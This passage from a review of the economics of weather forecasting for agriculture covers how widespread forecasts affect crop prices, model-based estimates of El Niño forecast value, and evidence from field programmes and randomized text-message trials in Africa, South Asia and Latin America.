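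The most important reply to Lave and Babcock is that many farmers barely affect the price they sell at. Babcock accepted that if a forecast covers a small part of the supply, the price does not change and growers keep the gain. Suppose a region grows 5% of the world's crop, the world elasticity of demand is −0.4, and forecasts raise the region's output by 2%. World output rises by 0.1%, the price falls by 0.25%, and the revenue of the region's growers rises by about 1.7%.

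Growers elsewhere, however, earn 0.25% less. They supply 19 times as much of the crop as the region does, so their combined loss is more than two and a half times the region's gain, though the loss is somewhat smaller if they respond to the lower price by growing less. A government that counts only its own farmers' income would miss this loss and judge the forecast a success.

In simulations of the wheat trade, growers need not lose when forecasts spread widely. Rubas, Mjelde and Love (2003), in *Wheat Trade and the Adoption of ENSO-Based Forecasts*, simulated world trade with forecasts based on the El Niño cycle. Producers were better off on average if everybody adopted the forecasts, though adoption led to substantial losses in some years. The first to adopt gained most, and their advantage shrank quickly as others followed. Rosenthal, Mjelde and colleagues (2007), in *How adoption rates,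 timing, and ceilings affect the value of ENSO-based climate forecasts*, simulated different rates of adoption by American, Canadian and Australian farmers, and early adopters again did best.

Growers also keep the gain when a forecast saves inputs. If it lets them skip a spraying that rain would have washed off, neither the harvest nor the price changes. A drought forecast that leads everyone to spend less, like the one for the one-hectare farm in its dry season, may even shrink the harvest and raise the price.

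Farmers who eat much of what they grow can gain even when the price falls. In the first example, where output rises by 2% and the price falls by 5%, a family that eats the same amount as before gains if it normally sells less than 38% of its harvest. Families that buy some of their food also gain from the lower price. Farmers who sell most of their crop lose, and perhaps some labourers do too, since forecasts can also change rural wages.

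### Today's programmes and the missing market tests

A text-message service that reaches a few thousand farmers probably has a negligible effect on prices, like Lave's single grower, unless they all sell perishable vegetables in the same town. The monsoon forecasts that 38 million Indian farmers received in 2025 are closer to his case of a whole industry. Several things soften the effect there. Many of these families eat part of their harvest, a good onset forecast saves seed that would otherwise die, and the government buys part of the rice crop at a set price. Economists have done little to measure the remaining effect with market data.

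Antonovitz (1991), in *Market-Level Measures of the Value of Weather Information*, extends Babcock's model to any pattern of weather and derives equations that use observed prices, harvests and weather to estimate consumers' and producers' gains separately. The paper also proposes a way to check whether farmers foresee prices as the model assumes, but it contains no estimates. Antonovitz and Roe (1984), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Approach to the Value of Information*, used US cattle market data from 1970 to 1980 and found that producers and consumers each gained from better price information in some periods and lost in others, though weather forecasts may work differently.

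Randomized trials can easily miss a fall in the market price, because it affects farmers with and without forecasts alike when they sell in the same market. In a trial in Pakistan, farmers who got forecasts received lower prices for their crops, but a fall in the market price would have lowered the comparison farmers' prices too. In the raisin arithmetic, if nearly every grower has the forecast, those with it earn $96.90 and those without it earn $95. In a trial, researchers would correctly find that the forecast raised income by 2%, even though every grower earned less than the $100 she would have made if nobody had received one. To detect the loss, researchers would have to send forecasts to whole markets and compare them with markets that received none.

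## 1980s to 2008: El Niño forecasts, high values in models and little use in fields

Lave estimated the value of a three-week rain forecast that nobody could supply. In the 1980s, meteorologists found that they could estimate the chance of a wet or dry season months ahead in regions affected by El Niño. Economists calculated that such forecasts would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to American agriculture. But when governments in southern Africa and north-eastern Brazil issued them to poor farmers in the 1990s, few could use them, and some probably ended up worse off.

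### Why El Niño made seasonal forecasts possible

The atmosphere changes too quickly for anyone to forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead, but the ocean changes slowly. Once El Niño has warmed the tropical Pacific, or La Niña has cooled it, the water typically stays that way for 12 to 18 months, changing the chances of rain over farmland thousands of kilometres away.

In *Improving El Niño Forecasting*, a collection of studies for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Weiher (2000) dates the breakthrough in forecasting to 1969, when the meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes recognized that the ocean and the atmosphere drive the cycle by acting on each other, so a model of both could predict it. An international research programme, TOGA, worked from 1985 to 1995 on the measurements and models this required. In 1995 the US National Weather Service began to publish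 outlooks for temperature and rainfall up to a year ahead.

Weiher put the accuracy of El Niño forecasts at about 70% a year ahead. That now looks optimistic beside the lead time of three to four months that Bauer and colleagues gave in 2015, though the two may have measured accuracy differently. Even a correct El Niño forecast can lead to a wrong forecast of the weather on land. Six months before the winter of 1997–98, the National Weather Service correctly forecast heavy rain in California and along the Gulf Coast. Its forecasts for the following spring were poor because the winds did not follow the pattern of earlier El Niños.

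### From a type of year to a dollar figure

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *The Value of Improved ENSO Prediction to U.S. Agriculture* (1998), by the statistician Andrew Solow and colleagues, which Weiher reprinted. ENSO stands for El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the technical name for the whole cycle.

Solow and colleagues first sorted the years 1947 to 1986 by the temperature of the Pacific into nine El Niño years, 12 La Niña years and 19 neutral ones. For each type of year, they worked out the typical weather at 54 stations across the country. They fed that weather into a crop model, which calculates plant growth from heat, water and nutrients, to estimate the yields of ten crops in each region and type of year.

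Next, a model farmer in each region chose which crops to plant. Without a forecast, she planted the same mix every year, the one that was best on average, but with a forecast she could change the mix.

The next table shows how this works on one farm. Solow and colleagues simulated the yields for Bridgeville, Delaware. The profits are based on invented but plausible prices and costs: corn sells for $2.50 a bushel and costs $200 an acre to grow, while soybeans sell for $6 a bushel and cost $110 an acre.

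| Type of year | Share of years | Corn yield (bushels per acre) | Soybean yield (bushels per acre) | Corn profit | Soybean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47% | 122 | 36 | $105 | $106 |
| El Niño | 23% | 110 | 29 | $75 | $64 |
| La Niña | 30% | 118 | 36 | $95 | $106 |

Without a forecast, the farmer grows soybeans every year and earns $96.34 an acre on average. With a perfect forecast, she would switch to corn before each El Niño and average $98.87. The forecast is worth $2.53 an acre because she earns $11 more an acre in 23% of years and nothing extra in the rest.

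A less accurate forecast is worth less because the Delaware farmer sometimes switches to corn in the wrong year. In the case Solow and colleagues called "modest," forecasters get each type of year right 60% of the time, and when they predict an El Niño, one comes only about half the time. With that forecast, she gains $0.93 an acre.

An El Niño forecast can have little value even when El Niño changes yields a great deal. In Corpus Christi, Texas, El Niño raised the simulated yields of corn, cotton and sorghum by 28–30% each. The best crop in an ordinary year would probably still be best in an El Niño year, so a farmer who could change only her choice of crops would have little use for the forecast.

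Finally, a market model added up the harvests from all regions, found the prices at which they would sell, and calculated the combined gain to farmers and consumers.

### What the models estimated

Solow and colleagues estimated that a perfect El Niño forecast would be worth $323 million a year in 1995 dollars. A modest forecast, right 60% of the time, would be worth $240 million, and one right 80% of the time would be worth $266 million. The modest forecast therefore provided about three-quarters of the value of a perfect one, compared with a little more than a third in the Delaware example. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% added $26 million, and raising it from 80% to 100% added another $57 million.

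These sums are large compared with the cost of the forecasts, but they are only 1–2% of American farmers' net income. Even a perfect forecast is worth about $2.50 a hectare across the roughly 130 million hectares of crops in the United States. An El Niño year cost farmers and consumers about $2.5 billion compared with a neutral year, and most of that loss would occur even if everyone knew El Niño was coming.

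The researchers gave reasons why the estimate might be too low or too high. It could be too low because the farmers in their model changed only which crops they planted, not how much fertilizer they used or when they harvested. It could be too high because every farmer in the model heard the forecast, understood how often it was wrong and responded in the best possible way. The model's farmers also started with no idea what kind of year was coming, so, as with the "completely ignorant" pear growers in Oregon, the estimate is too high if real farmers already know something about the year ahead.

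Like the earlier estimate by Adams and colleagues, the total includes consumers' savings, so farmers as a group could still lose money. In 1999 the US National Academies described how forecasts could help farmers at insurers' expense. A farmer with crop insurance might gamble on seed that suits the forecast weather and leave the insurer to pay if the crop fails.

*The value of ENSO information to agriculture* (2000) extended the approach to include the strength of each El Niño or La Niña and world trade, and estimated the information's value at about $450 million a year. Kevin McNew, in Weiher's collection, studied storage instead of planting. Traders store corn in case the next harvest is poor, and if they could foresee El Niño and La Niña perfectly a year ahead, they could hold about 8% less. McNew estimated the gain to farmers and consumers at nearly $240 million a year.

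NOAA's economists used the farm estimates to justify public spending. In the same volume, Peter Sassone and Weiher compared the benefits to US agriculture with the cost of TOGA and the forecasting system that would follow it. They found a return of at least 13–26% a year, well above the 7% the federal government usually required. The range depended partly on how many farmers would use the forecasts, and Sassone and Weiher admitted there was no sound basis for predicting that number.

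Jones and colleagues (2000), in *Potential benefits of climate forecasting to agriculture*, estimated the value of forecasts to single farms in Tifton, Georgia, and in Pergamino, on the Argentine Pampas. The values below are in dollars per hectare, averaged over all years, and assume perfect forecasts.

| What the farmer knows in advance | What she changes | Tifton | Pergamino |
|---|---|---|---|
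| Type of year (El Niño, La Niña or neutral) | Mix of crops | $3–6 | $9–15 |
| Type of year | How she grows maize | $13 | $15 |
| Whether the season will be wet, average or dry | How she grows maize | about $17 | about $26 |
| The weather on every day of the season | How she grows maize | about $190 | about $190 |

The ranges in the first row reflect differences in farmers' wealth and dislike of risk. Elsewhere in the Pampas, changing the mix of crops was worth up to $35. Even a perfect El Niño forecast gives a maize grower only 7–8% of what she could earn by knowing each day's weather in advance, because seasons of the same type differ greatly. A forecast of the season's rainfall would be worth more, but it is harder to make.

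Meza, Hansen and Osgood (2008) reviewed these calculations in *Economic value of seasonal climate forecasts for agriculture* and concluded that the picture was "still incomplete and often biased". Researchers had studied a narrow range of farms and places, considered too few ways farmers could respond, and not used the best forecasts then available. They had also ignored the possibility of a forecast leading a farmer to change her whole way of farming, and this omission could make the estimates too low. The review ended with six recommendations for making ex ante estimates more realistic.

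Few studies measured what farmers earned after receiving a forecast. Soares and colleagues (2018) still found that research on the value of seasonal forecasts concentrated on ex ante estimates. Meanwhile, researchers had observed what happened when real farmers received seasonal forecasts.

### Zimbabwe, 1997–98

Zimbabwe looked like a good place to use El Niño forecasts. According to Down To Earth's *Forecasting famine*, Mark Cane and two colleagues had found that the country's maize harvest followed El Niño more closely than it followed rainfall. In September 1997, as a very strong El Niño developed, forecasters from across southern Africa met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a single forecast, because several competing ones had confused decision makers.

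The forecast for January to March, the main rains, gave Zimbabwe a 50% chance of below-normal rain, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 15% chance of above-normal rain. Forecasters usually define these categories so that each has occurred in a third of past years. The forecast therefore raised the chance of below-normal rain from about 33% to 50% and left the chance of near-normal rain almost unchanged.

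According to Anthony Patt's account for the publisher Tudor Rose, the media then reported that the "mother of all El Niños" was on its way and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many farmers understood the forecast to mean no rain at all. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land, some by choice and others because they couldn't get credit. Rainfall turned out near normal, and critics accused the weather service of having misled people into a smaller harvest.

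The forecast had given near-normal rain about a one-in-three chance, so it was not necessarily wrong. But a farmer who left most of her field empty would still have lost the crop she could have grown there.

She also could not always have protected herself by ignoring the forecast, as the theory of the value of information assumes she could, because her bank might hear it too and refuse her a loan. A forecast can therefore be valuable to the bank and harmful to the farmer, even if it is accurate and she understands it perfectly.

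It is hard to say how much the drought warnings reduced Zimbabwe's 1998 maize harvest. FAO's bulletin *Zimbabwe (17 November)* (1997) put the 1997 harvest at 2.2 million tonnes, slightly above average. *Zimbabwe (2 June)* (1998) gave the official estimate for 1998 as 1.47 million tonnes, about a third less but much better than people had expected when the season began. An earlier bulletin, *Zimbabwe (11 February)*, attributed the reduced planting to both the late rains and "repeated drought warning". The rains were also erratic, so the harvest would probably have fallen somewhat without any forecast.

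El Niño did less damage across the region than forecasters had feared. Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Swaziland had plentiful rain and above-average cereal harvests, according to FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages* (1998), while dry spells hurt crops in six other countries, including Zimbabwe and South Africa.

In South Africa's North West province, smallholders also heard repeated warnings that season and planted less land. They took steps to keep moisture in the soil and found work off the farm. *Lessons from integrated seasonal forecast-crop modelling in Africa* counts this as a success because it shows that smallholders can act on a forecast. In Zimbabwe, critics treated much the same response as evidence of harm. The change in behaviour alone doesn't show whether planting less was a good decision, which depends on what the unplanted land would have yielded and what the farmers earned elsewhere.

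Most small farmers in the region may not have heard the forecast. Researchers who interviewed small-scale farmers in Namibia and Tanzania found that fewer than half had received it before the season, and that those who had often confused it with other news about El Niño. Lack of credit, seed, fertilizer and draught animals seemed to hold farmers back even more than lack of information.

### Ceará, Brazil

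Farmers in Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, did hear the forecasts. El Niño strongly affects the rains there, and the state's meteorological agency, FUNCEME, had issued seasonal forecasts for years. In *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues surveyed 484 families in six parts of the state in 1998, and 120 families in 2000. Virtually all the households knew of FUNCEME and followed its forecasts on radio or television.

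Few of the families could do much with the forecasts. The researchers put 60% of the families in their most vulnerable group, based on land, animals and income. Large ranchers could move cattle to wetter areas, and farmers with irrigation could switch crops to profit from scarcity. Most other families had no crop or method that would do better in a drought, and would have planted the same way even with a perfect forecast. The main protections against drought were government pensions and money from children who had moved away.

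FUNCEME also forecast total rainfall for a wide area, but farmers needed to know how the rain would be spread over the season and whether it would fall on their own land. People in the region call a year with enough rain at the wrong times a "green drought". In 1997–98 the agency forecast below-normal rain, and that season's drought destroyed up to 80% of crops in some areas. Yet many farmers thought the forecast had been wrong, and FUNCEME lost much of its credibility.

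Its link with state aid made this worse. The state government used FUNCEME's forecast to decide when to provide seed and credit, so many farmers blamed the forecast when they received neither. Some seem to have believed that the forecasters could influence the weather. The state later stopped tying seed and credit to the forecast, and farmers could then decide for themselves when to plant.

Government agencies had more room to respond than farmers. The state's civil defence and water agencies used the forecasts to prepare for drought, but none of the six local governments in the study took any steps before the 1998 drought, despite a strong warning. Lemos and colleagues concluded that forecasts had the most potential when used by these public bodies. They also doubted that more accurate forecasts would be better used, because politicians could use even a poor forecast for their own purposes.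 Later research in India, on places where monsoon forecasts differ in accuracy, offers a better test of whether accuracy builds trust.

### Herders and farmers who heard the forecast

Farmers and herders who hear a forecast may not change their expectations. Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues (2007), in *Bayesian herders*, studied livestock herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya, only a minority of whom had received seasonal forecasts. Those who had received them adjusted their expectations when the forecast was for below-normal rain, but not when it was for above-normal rain. They apparently paid attention mainly to the danger of drought. This suggests that a forecast could help herders avoid losses, but only if they acted on it. Herders can move their animals after seeing where rain has fallen, so a forecast is probably less valuable to them than to a farmer who has to sow before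 knowing how much rain will fall.

In Zimbabwe, Patt and two colleagues tested whether farmers could use probabilities if someone explained them. Almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities bet on a modified roulette wheel that was half red and half green. A winning bet on red paid two Zimbabwe dollars and one on green paid three, so the best strategy was always to bet on green. At first nearly everyone placed some bets on red. By the end almost half bet only on green, including close to 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men, according to Tudor Rose.

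In another game the wheel showed "good rains" and "drought", and farmers chose a crop. Maize paid five dollars with good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid three dollars with good rains and two in a drought. Maize is the better bet when good rains are more than 50% likely. Farmers changed their crop choices as the researchers changed the odds.

These payoffs roughly show what the 1997 forecast should have meant. If below-normal rain counts as drought, the usual chance of good rains is two in three, and maize pays $3.33 on average against $2.67 for millet. The forecast lowered the chance to one in two, at which both crops pay $2.50 on average. A farmer might sensibly have planted more millet. Under the game's payoffs she had no reason to leave land empty, although the game ignores the cost of seed.

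From 2000 to 2004, the researchers held a workshop before each season in four farming communities, inviting about 50 farmers to each. Farmers reviewed the previous season and described the local signs they used to predict the next. The researchers then explained the official forecast, which had come out only days earlier, and used local rainfall records to show what it meant in millimetres. Agricultural advisers suggested suitable crop varieties and planting dates.

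In *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*, Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) surveyed households that had attended forecast workshops and households that had not. They did this after the 2003 and 2004 harvests and obtained usable data from 495 households. They compared each farmer's harvest with that farmer's past harvests to allow for differences in land and skill.

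| | Rainfall | Difference in harvest, farmers who used the forecast against those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Below normal | +3.6% (not statistically significant) |
| 2004 | Near normal | +18.7% (significant at the 90% level) |
| Both years | | +9.4% (significant at the 95% level) |

Tudor Rose calls these the most convincing data to date that forecasts could benefit subsistence farmers, but they leave considerable doubt. The researchers compared farmers who said they had changed a decision because of the forecast with farmers who said they had not, rather than choosing at random who would use it. Farmers who changed a decision may have had more cash, labour or seed to do so, and comparing each farmer with her own past does not remove such advantages if they were new that year. Farmers also estimated their own yields and reported their use of the forecast after the harvest, when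 those with a good crop may have been more willing to credit the forecast.

The researchers could compare farmers who attended the workshops with those who did not in only two of the four communities, because in the other two the attenders were unusually good farmers. In the two communities they could compare, a majority of attenders said they had used the forecast, against about 10% of farmers who had heard it some other way, such as on the radio. This fivefold difference is much easier to believe than the yield gain, although people who have just spent a day with researchers may be inclined to say they took the advice.

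If both results are right, the average gain is still small without workshops. If one listener in ten uses the forecast and harvests 9.4% more, the average harvest rises by less than 1%. If half of them use it, the average rises by almost 5%. Farmers could hear essentially the same forecast on the radio, so any gain from the workshops came from the explanation and the presence of advisers, not from a more accurate forecast. The survey measured harvests, not profit, so it leaves out what farmers spent on different seed or extra labour.

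### The estimates since 2008

Later reviewers have found the same gap between what models predict and what researchers have measured. *The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a World Bank review (Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, September 2025), covered 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on agriculture, energy, transport and disaster management. Most of the articles used theoretical models, and fewer used observations or experiments. Estimates for the same part of a sector could differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

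The reviewers used regression analysis to find what distinguishes high estimates from low ones. Theoretical studies tended to report significantly larger values than studies based on data, and studies of richer countries tended to report larger values than studies of poorer ones. The difference between theoretical and data-based studies would be expected if model farmers use forecasts better than real ones do. It does not prove the models wrong, since modellers can also value perfect forecasts, which no experiment can offer.

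The review's harshest criticism is of policy reports, the documents most likely to reach a finance ministry. These reports mostly relied on rough calculations or on benefit transfer, which means applying a value estimated in one place to another. The value often came from an earlier report that had itself borrowed it, rather than from the original research. A figure can then look well established because many reports repeat it, even if it comes from one old calculation whose assumptions are no longer mentioned, as happened with Lave's raisin estimate.

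The World Bank's main findings combine four sectors. For agriculture alone, *Economic value of agro-meteorological services* (Manzvera and Anaman, 2026) reviews 69 studies, mostly of seasonal forecasts, and pools 27 of them into an average value of $0.59 billion a year. This average is of very little use for estimating the value to any particular country or farmer, because some studies value forecasts for a whole nation and others for a single group of farms, and the result depends heavily on how many of each are included. Studies from the Americas gave the highest values, largely because many of them covered whole countries. African studies, about 15% of the total, mostly covered individual farms and gave lower values.

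Many studies don't explain how a forecast is supposed to change what a farmer does. For *A global meta-analysis of climate services and decision-making in agriculture* (2021), Born, Prager and colleagues searched for papers that linked a specific forecast to a specific farm decision. They found only 41, covering 186 decisions. Farmers or researchers most often used seasonal rainfall forecasts, particularly to choose a sowing date. The count includes decisions that a forecast could change as well as those that it did change. They also argued that a farmer who hears a forecast of a bad season and works elsewhere for that season has used the forecast successfully.

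## 2009 to 2025: trials of forecasts sent by mobile phone

In Zimbabwe, farmers who said they had used a seasonal forecast harvested more than those who said they hadn't, but nobody could tell whether the forecast or some other advantage explained the difference. Mobile phones gave researchers a way to find out, because text messages and recorded calls cost very little and a computer can pick at random who receives them. Since 2009 researchers have run trials this way in India, Colombia, Ghana, Benin, Pakistan and elsewhere. Most found that farmers changed what they did, but few found a clear gain in profit.

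### What randomization adds

Suppose 1,000 farmers in a district want a forecast service, and researchers choose 500 of them by lottery to receive it. On average, the two groups will have about the same land, cash, skill and weather, and will also be alike in traits that no survey measures, such as ambition. If the farmers with the forecast then earn $20 more on average, either the forecast or chance caused the gap, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large.

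Researchers usually compare everyone they sent the forecast to with everyone they didn't, whether or not people listened. Statisticians call the result the intention-to-treat effect. Comparing only the listeners would lose the benefit of random assignment, because farmers who choose to listen may differ from those who don't. A government also needs the intention-to-treat effect to decide whether to send messages to everyone.

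Farmers who receive a forecast may share it with neighbours who don't. Both groups then benefit, so the gap between them shrinks even though the forecast is doing more good. Researchers can limit such spillovers by choosing at random which villages, rather than which farmers, receive the forecast. But farmers in one village share the same rain, soil and traders, so 50 farmers in a single village provide much less information than 50 farmers in 50 villages. A village-level trial therefore needs many villages as well as many farmers.

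### Prices and weather in the same messages

The first of these trials, reported in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012), tested a commercial service called Reuters Market Light in 100 villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The service texted subscribers market prices, weather forecasts and crop advice. Farmers said the messages had influenced some of their decisions, and there were small signs that they sold in different markets and graded their crops more. But the service had no detectable effect on the prices they received, the value they added to their crops, their losses from rainstorms or their growing methods.

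Farmers may have overlooked the forecasts among the other messages. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized studies, reports in its summary of the trial, *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*, that the service sent 75 to 100 texts a month for about $1.50. Only 0.4% of the state's farmers had subscribed by 2010.

The next trial also combined weather and price information. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *The Impact of Receiving Price and Climate Information in the Agricultural Sector*, recruited 500 farmers through two irrigation associations in Boyacá, Colombia, and randomly chose 255 to receive text messages. Over the second half of 2009, each received about 144 messages on prices and 34 on the weather. The national weather institute supplied a weekly report with temperatures, the chance of rain, and warnings of drought,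 flood and frost.

Farmers who received the messages were 11 to 14 percentage points less likely to lose part of a crop. This is a large effect, since about half of all the farmers had reported such a loss before the trial. The researchers found no significant change in farm revenue or household spending, but they surveyed the farmers only two or three months after the messages began, which left little time for income to change. The short interval also makes the fall in crop losses a little surprising, since some of the crops must already have been well grown when the first forecast arrived.

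The published article, *The impact of receiving SMS price and weather information* (Camacho and Conover, 2019), focuses more on how farmers used the messages. Small farmers planted more of the crops whose prices they received, and larger ones looked for new markets. Sale prices did not differ significantly between farmers who received the messages and those who did not, and Camacho and Conover concluded that farmers' welfare does not always improve in the short run. Farmers who received the messages spent about $103 less on labour, though this estimate is imprecise.

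Neither trial can isolate the effect of the weather forecasts, because no group received forecasts without price information. The later trials were better at isolating it.

### Ghana and Benin

In northern Ghana, researchers tested forecasts from Ignitia, the company whose subscribers had reported in a 2018 survey that they earned $476 more a year. *Information, Market Access and Risk* (Udry 2019) describes the design. From 162 farming communities with 20 sample households each, researchers chose 108 at random and texted forecasts to ten of the households in each. The other 54 communities received none. Farmers got a seasonal forecast for choosing crops, a monthly one for choosing a planting date, and daily ones with the likely time and intensity of rain.

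This design measures spillovers as well as direct effects, because the ten households without the texts in each forecast community can be compared with households in communities where nobody had them. The households without the texts behaved almost the same as their neighbours who had them, probably because news of the forecast spread within hours. On days when Ignitia forecast rain, both groups were about 40% more likely to plant than farmers in the comparison communities, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Disseminating Innovative Resources and Technologies to Smallholder Farmers in Ghana* (2018), a brief on the preliminary results.

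Farmers without the forecasts tended to stay out of the field when rain was coming. The researchers think these farmers could sense the rain but couldn't easily tell whether it would be light, which helps seeds germinate, or heavy, which washes them out. Farmers who got the forecasts by text could plant before light rain.

The forecasts had no discernible effect on profit. One possible reason is that they encouraged farmers both to plant and to apply fertilizer or pesticide on days of light to moderate rain. Farmers who planted on such days earned more, but those who applied fertilizer or pesticide on them earned less. These comparisons were not randomized, so they may partly reflect differences between farmers. If the timing did cause the differences in earnings, a message with advice on when to spray might have done more good than the forecast alone.

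Other features of the trial also make a gain hard to detect. The researchers counted the family's own labour as a cost, which put average farm profit close to zero before the trial, so small errors in measuring harvests or hours could hide a gain of a few dollars. All the communities could buy rainfall insurance, and many received free policies. The trial therefore measured what forecasts add for farmers who already have some protection against drought.

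Innovations for Poverty Action reports that 83% of the one-day forecasts were correct. This figure does not show how much better the forecasts were than climatology, because a forecaster who says "dry" every day can also be right on most days where rain is rare.

The pilot trial in Benin by Yegbemey, Bensch and Vance had more encouraging results, but a much smaller sample of 331 farmers in six villages. Farmers in villages that received forecasts by text spent less on labour and harvested more. A plausible explanation is that a farmer who knows it will rain tomorrow won't hire workers for a job that the rain would stop or undo.

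Six villages are too few to support much confidence in the result. There are at most 20 ways to divide them into a group that gets the forecast and a group that doesn't, so even if the forecast had no effect, the lottery would put the best-performing villages in the forecast group at least one time in 20. When the villages are split three and three, an equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so chance alone would produce a gap this extreme one time in ten. Researchers normally want that probability to be below one in 20. With six villages they can't achieve this, however large the effect, unless they make further assumptions about how villages differ.

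If a tenth of the variation in farmers' results comes from differences between villages, which is a modest assumption because farmers in the same village share the same rain, then 331 farmers in six villages provide about as much information as 52 farmers picked from all over the country.

### Pakistan: what happens when the neighbours have the forecast too

The largest trial, reported in *Learning from Weather Forecasts and Short-Run Adaptation* (Rudder and Viviano, 2024), covered 400,000 cotton growers in Punjab province, nearly a third of the growers there. The farmers were already receiving recorded calls with advice on growing cotton. During the 2022 season, a random share of them also received calls with a local forecast of rain and temperature two days ahead. Because both groups received the advice, any difference between them is due to the forecast.

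The researchers knew that cotton growers discuss the weather, but they could not randomly choose villages to receive the forecast because their list of phone numbers gave only each farmer's *tehsil*, an area about the size of a US county. Instead they used a saturation design, varying the share of farmers in each tehsil who received the forecast. One lottery assigned each of 35 tehsils a target share of about 10%, 40% or 60%, and another chose which farmers in each tehsil would receive the forecast. The researchers later raised all the shares, to as much as 85%.

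This divides farmers into four groups, according to whether they received the forecast and whether few or many of their neighbours did. Farmers who did not receive it, in tehsils where few others did, come closest to having no forecast at all. Comparing the other three groups with this one measures the effect of receiving the forecast alone, of only living near people who have it, and of both together.

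The next table combines the 40% and 60% tehsils, as Rudder and Viviano do in their main analysis. The first three rows show the share of farmers who did each job on a day without rain.

| | Few neighbours had it: not sent forecast | Few neighbours had it: sent forecast | Many neighbours had it: not sent forecast | Many neighbours had it: sent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated on a dry day | 22% | 26% | 33% | 37% |
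| Fertilized on a dry day | 17% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| Sprayed pesticide on a dry day | 22% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Yield (maunds of 40 kg per acre) | 11.5 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Input costs (rupees per acre) | 65,000 | 70,000 | 70,700 | 72,600 |
| Profit (rupees per acre) | 29,600 | 30,500 | 23,600 | 25,100 |

The first three rows show better timing, because irrigating just before rain wastes water and rain washes off fertilizer and pesticide. An ordinary trial in the tehsils where many farmers had the forecast would have compared 37% with 33% and estimated the forecast's effect at four or five percentage points, but the full difference from the first column is 15 points.

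That conclusion is uncertain, partly because it depends on comparing whole tehsils, only ten of which were in the low group. Farmers who were not sent the forecast were 10 percentage points more likely to irrigate on a dry day if many neighbours had it, but only 5 points more of them said that anyone had shared weather information with them, and they predicted the next day's rain hardly any better. Some may have copied their neighbours without discussing the weather, or had longer conversations with people they already talked to. The tehsils may also have differed by chance in how many dry days farmers had to choose from, although total rainfall was similar. The comparison within tehsils is safer and shows smaller effects. Farmers sent the forecast were about 4 points more likely to irrigate on a dry day and 3 points more likely to spray on one.

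The measure of rain is also crude. The satellite data show some rain on about 60% of the days in the season, and many of those days probably had too little to matter to a farmer. On an index combining all six farming jobs, including planting and applying weedkiller, the forecast had no significant effect on whether farmers avoided rain.

Yields were 3–7% higher in the other three groups than in the first column, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect, except for a marginally significant gain among farmers who had the forecast when few neighbours did. Farmers sent the forecast in the high-share tehsils spent 12% more on inputs, a statistically significant rise that Rudder and Viviano suggest came from rearranging irrigation and spraying at short notice. Profits in the high-share tehsils were 15–20% lower than in the first column, though this difference could also easily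 be due to chance.

The saturation design also comes close to the market test missing from the research on raisins and cotton, because it compares areas where many growers had a forecast with areas where few did. Growers in the high-share tehsils sold their cotton for 2–4% less, a difference that is also not distinguishable from zero. If the difference is real, Lave's explanation is unlikely, since the total harvest barely grew and the textile industry buys cotton from the entire province. Rudder and Viviano think that many farmers may have harvested at the same time and crowded the local market.

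The trial took place in 2022, the year of Pakistan's catastrophic floods, and farmers harvested about 12 maunds an acre, less than half of the 26 they had reported for the year before. Two days' warning of rain can do little for a flooded field. Around 1,400 farmers reported their yields and profits by phone about eight months after the season, so memory errors add to the uncertainty.

The calls increased farmers' access to forecasts only modestly. Half of the farmers who were not sent the calls had heard a forecast from an official source in the previous week, mostly on a phone, television or radio. The share was 12 percentage points higher among farmers who were sent the calls, and they listened to only about a fifth of them on average. The trial therefore tested a more local forecast in a place where forecasts were already common, and the same service might well have larger effects where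 farmers had no forecasts.

### Forecasts that come with advice

Two other programmes gave farmers forecasts along with advice on how to respond to the weather. In Odisha, in eastern India, the state government advises rice farmers through recorded calls that include weather advisories. Cole, Goldberg, Harigaya and Zhu tested the service in a randomized trial published in 2025. It raised profits by $4.50–13 per farmer on average and by $30–47 in areas that had too much rain, according to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), a review by the Innovation Commission, a University of Chicago group that promotes new farm technologies. The gap suggests that most of the benefit came from the areas with too much rain, where advice about the weather should help most. But the calls covered far more than the weather, so the trial can't show how much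 of the gain a forecast alone would have produced.

In Bangladesh, Barnett-Howell tested alerts about late blight, a potato disease that spreads in cool, damp weather and can destroy a field within days. The alerts used weather data to predict when the disease was likely, so that farmers could spray fungicide before it arrived instead of on a fixed schedule. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers who received the alerts spent 8% more on fertilizer and harvested 7% more. The alerts did not cover fertilizer, but a farmer who is less afraid of losing the whole crop has more reason to spend money on it, so protection against the weather can also raise yields by encouraging this spending.

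The farmers in Ghana, by contrast, had to work out for themselves that light rain is good for planting and bad for spraying. This is a reason to expect advice to help more than a forecast alone, but no trial in this section compared a forecast alone with the same forecast plus advice, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The table below sets the trials side by side.

| Place | What farmers received | Size | Decisions | Harvest | Profit or income |
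|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra, India | Prices, weather, crop advice | 100 villages | Little change | No detectable effect on storm losses | No detectable effect |
| Colombia | Prices, weather | 500 farmers | Used texts to plan planting and sales | Crop loss 11–14 points less likely | No significant change in revenue |
| Ghana | Daily, monthly and seasonal forecasts | 3,240 households, 162 communities | About 40% more likely to plant when rain was forecast | Not reported | No discernible effect |
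| Benin | Forecasts | 331 farmers, 6 villages | Spent less on labour | Higher | Lower labour cost |
| Pakistan | Two-day forecasts, added to crop advice | 400,000 farmers, 35 tehsils | More irrigation and spraying on dry days | 3–7% higher, imprecise | From 3% higher to 20% lower, imprecise |
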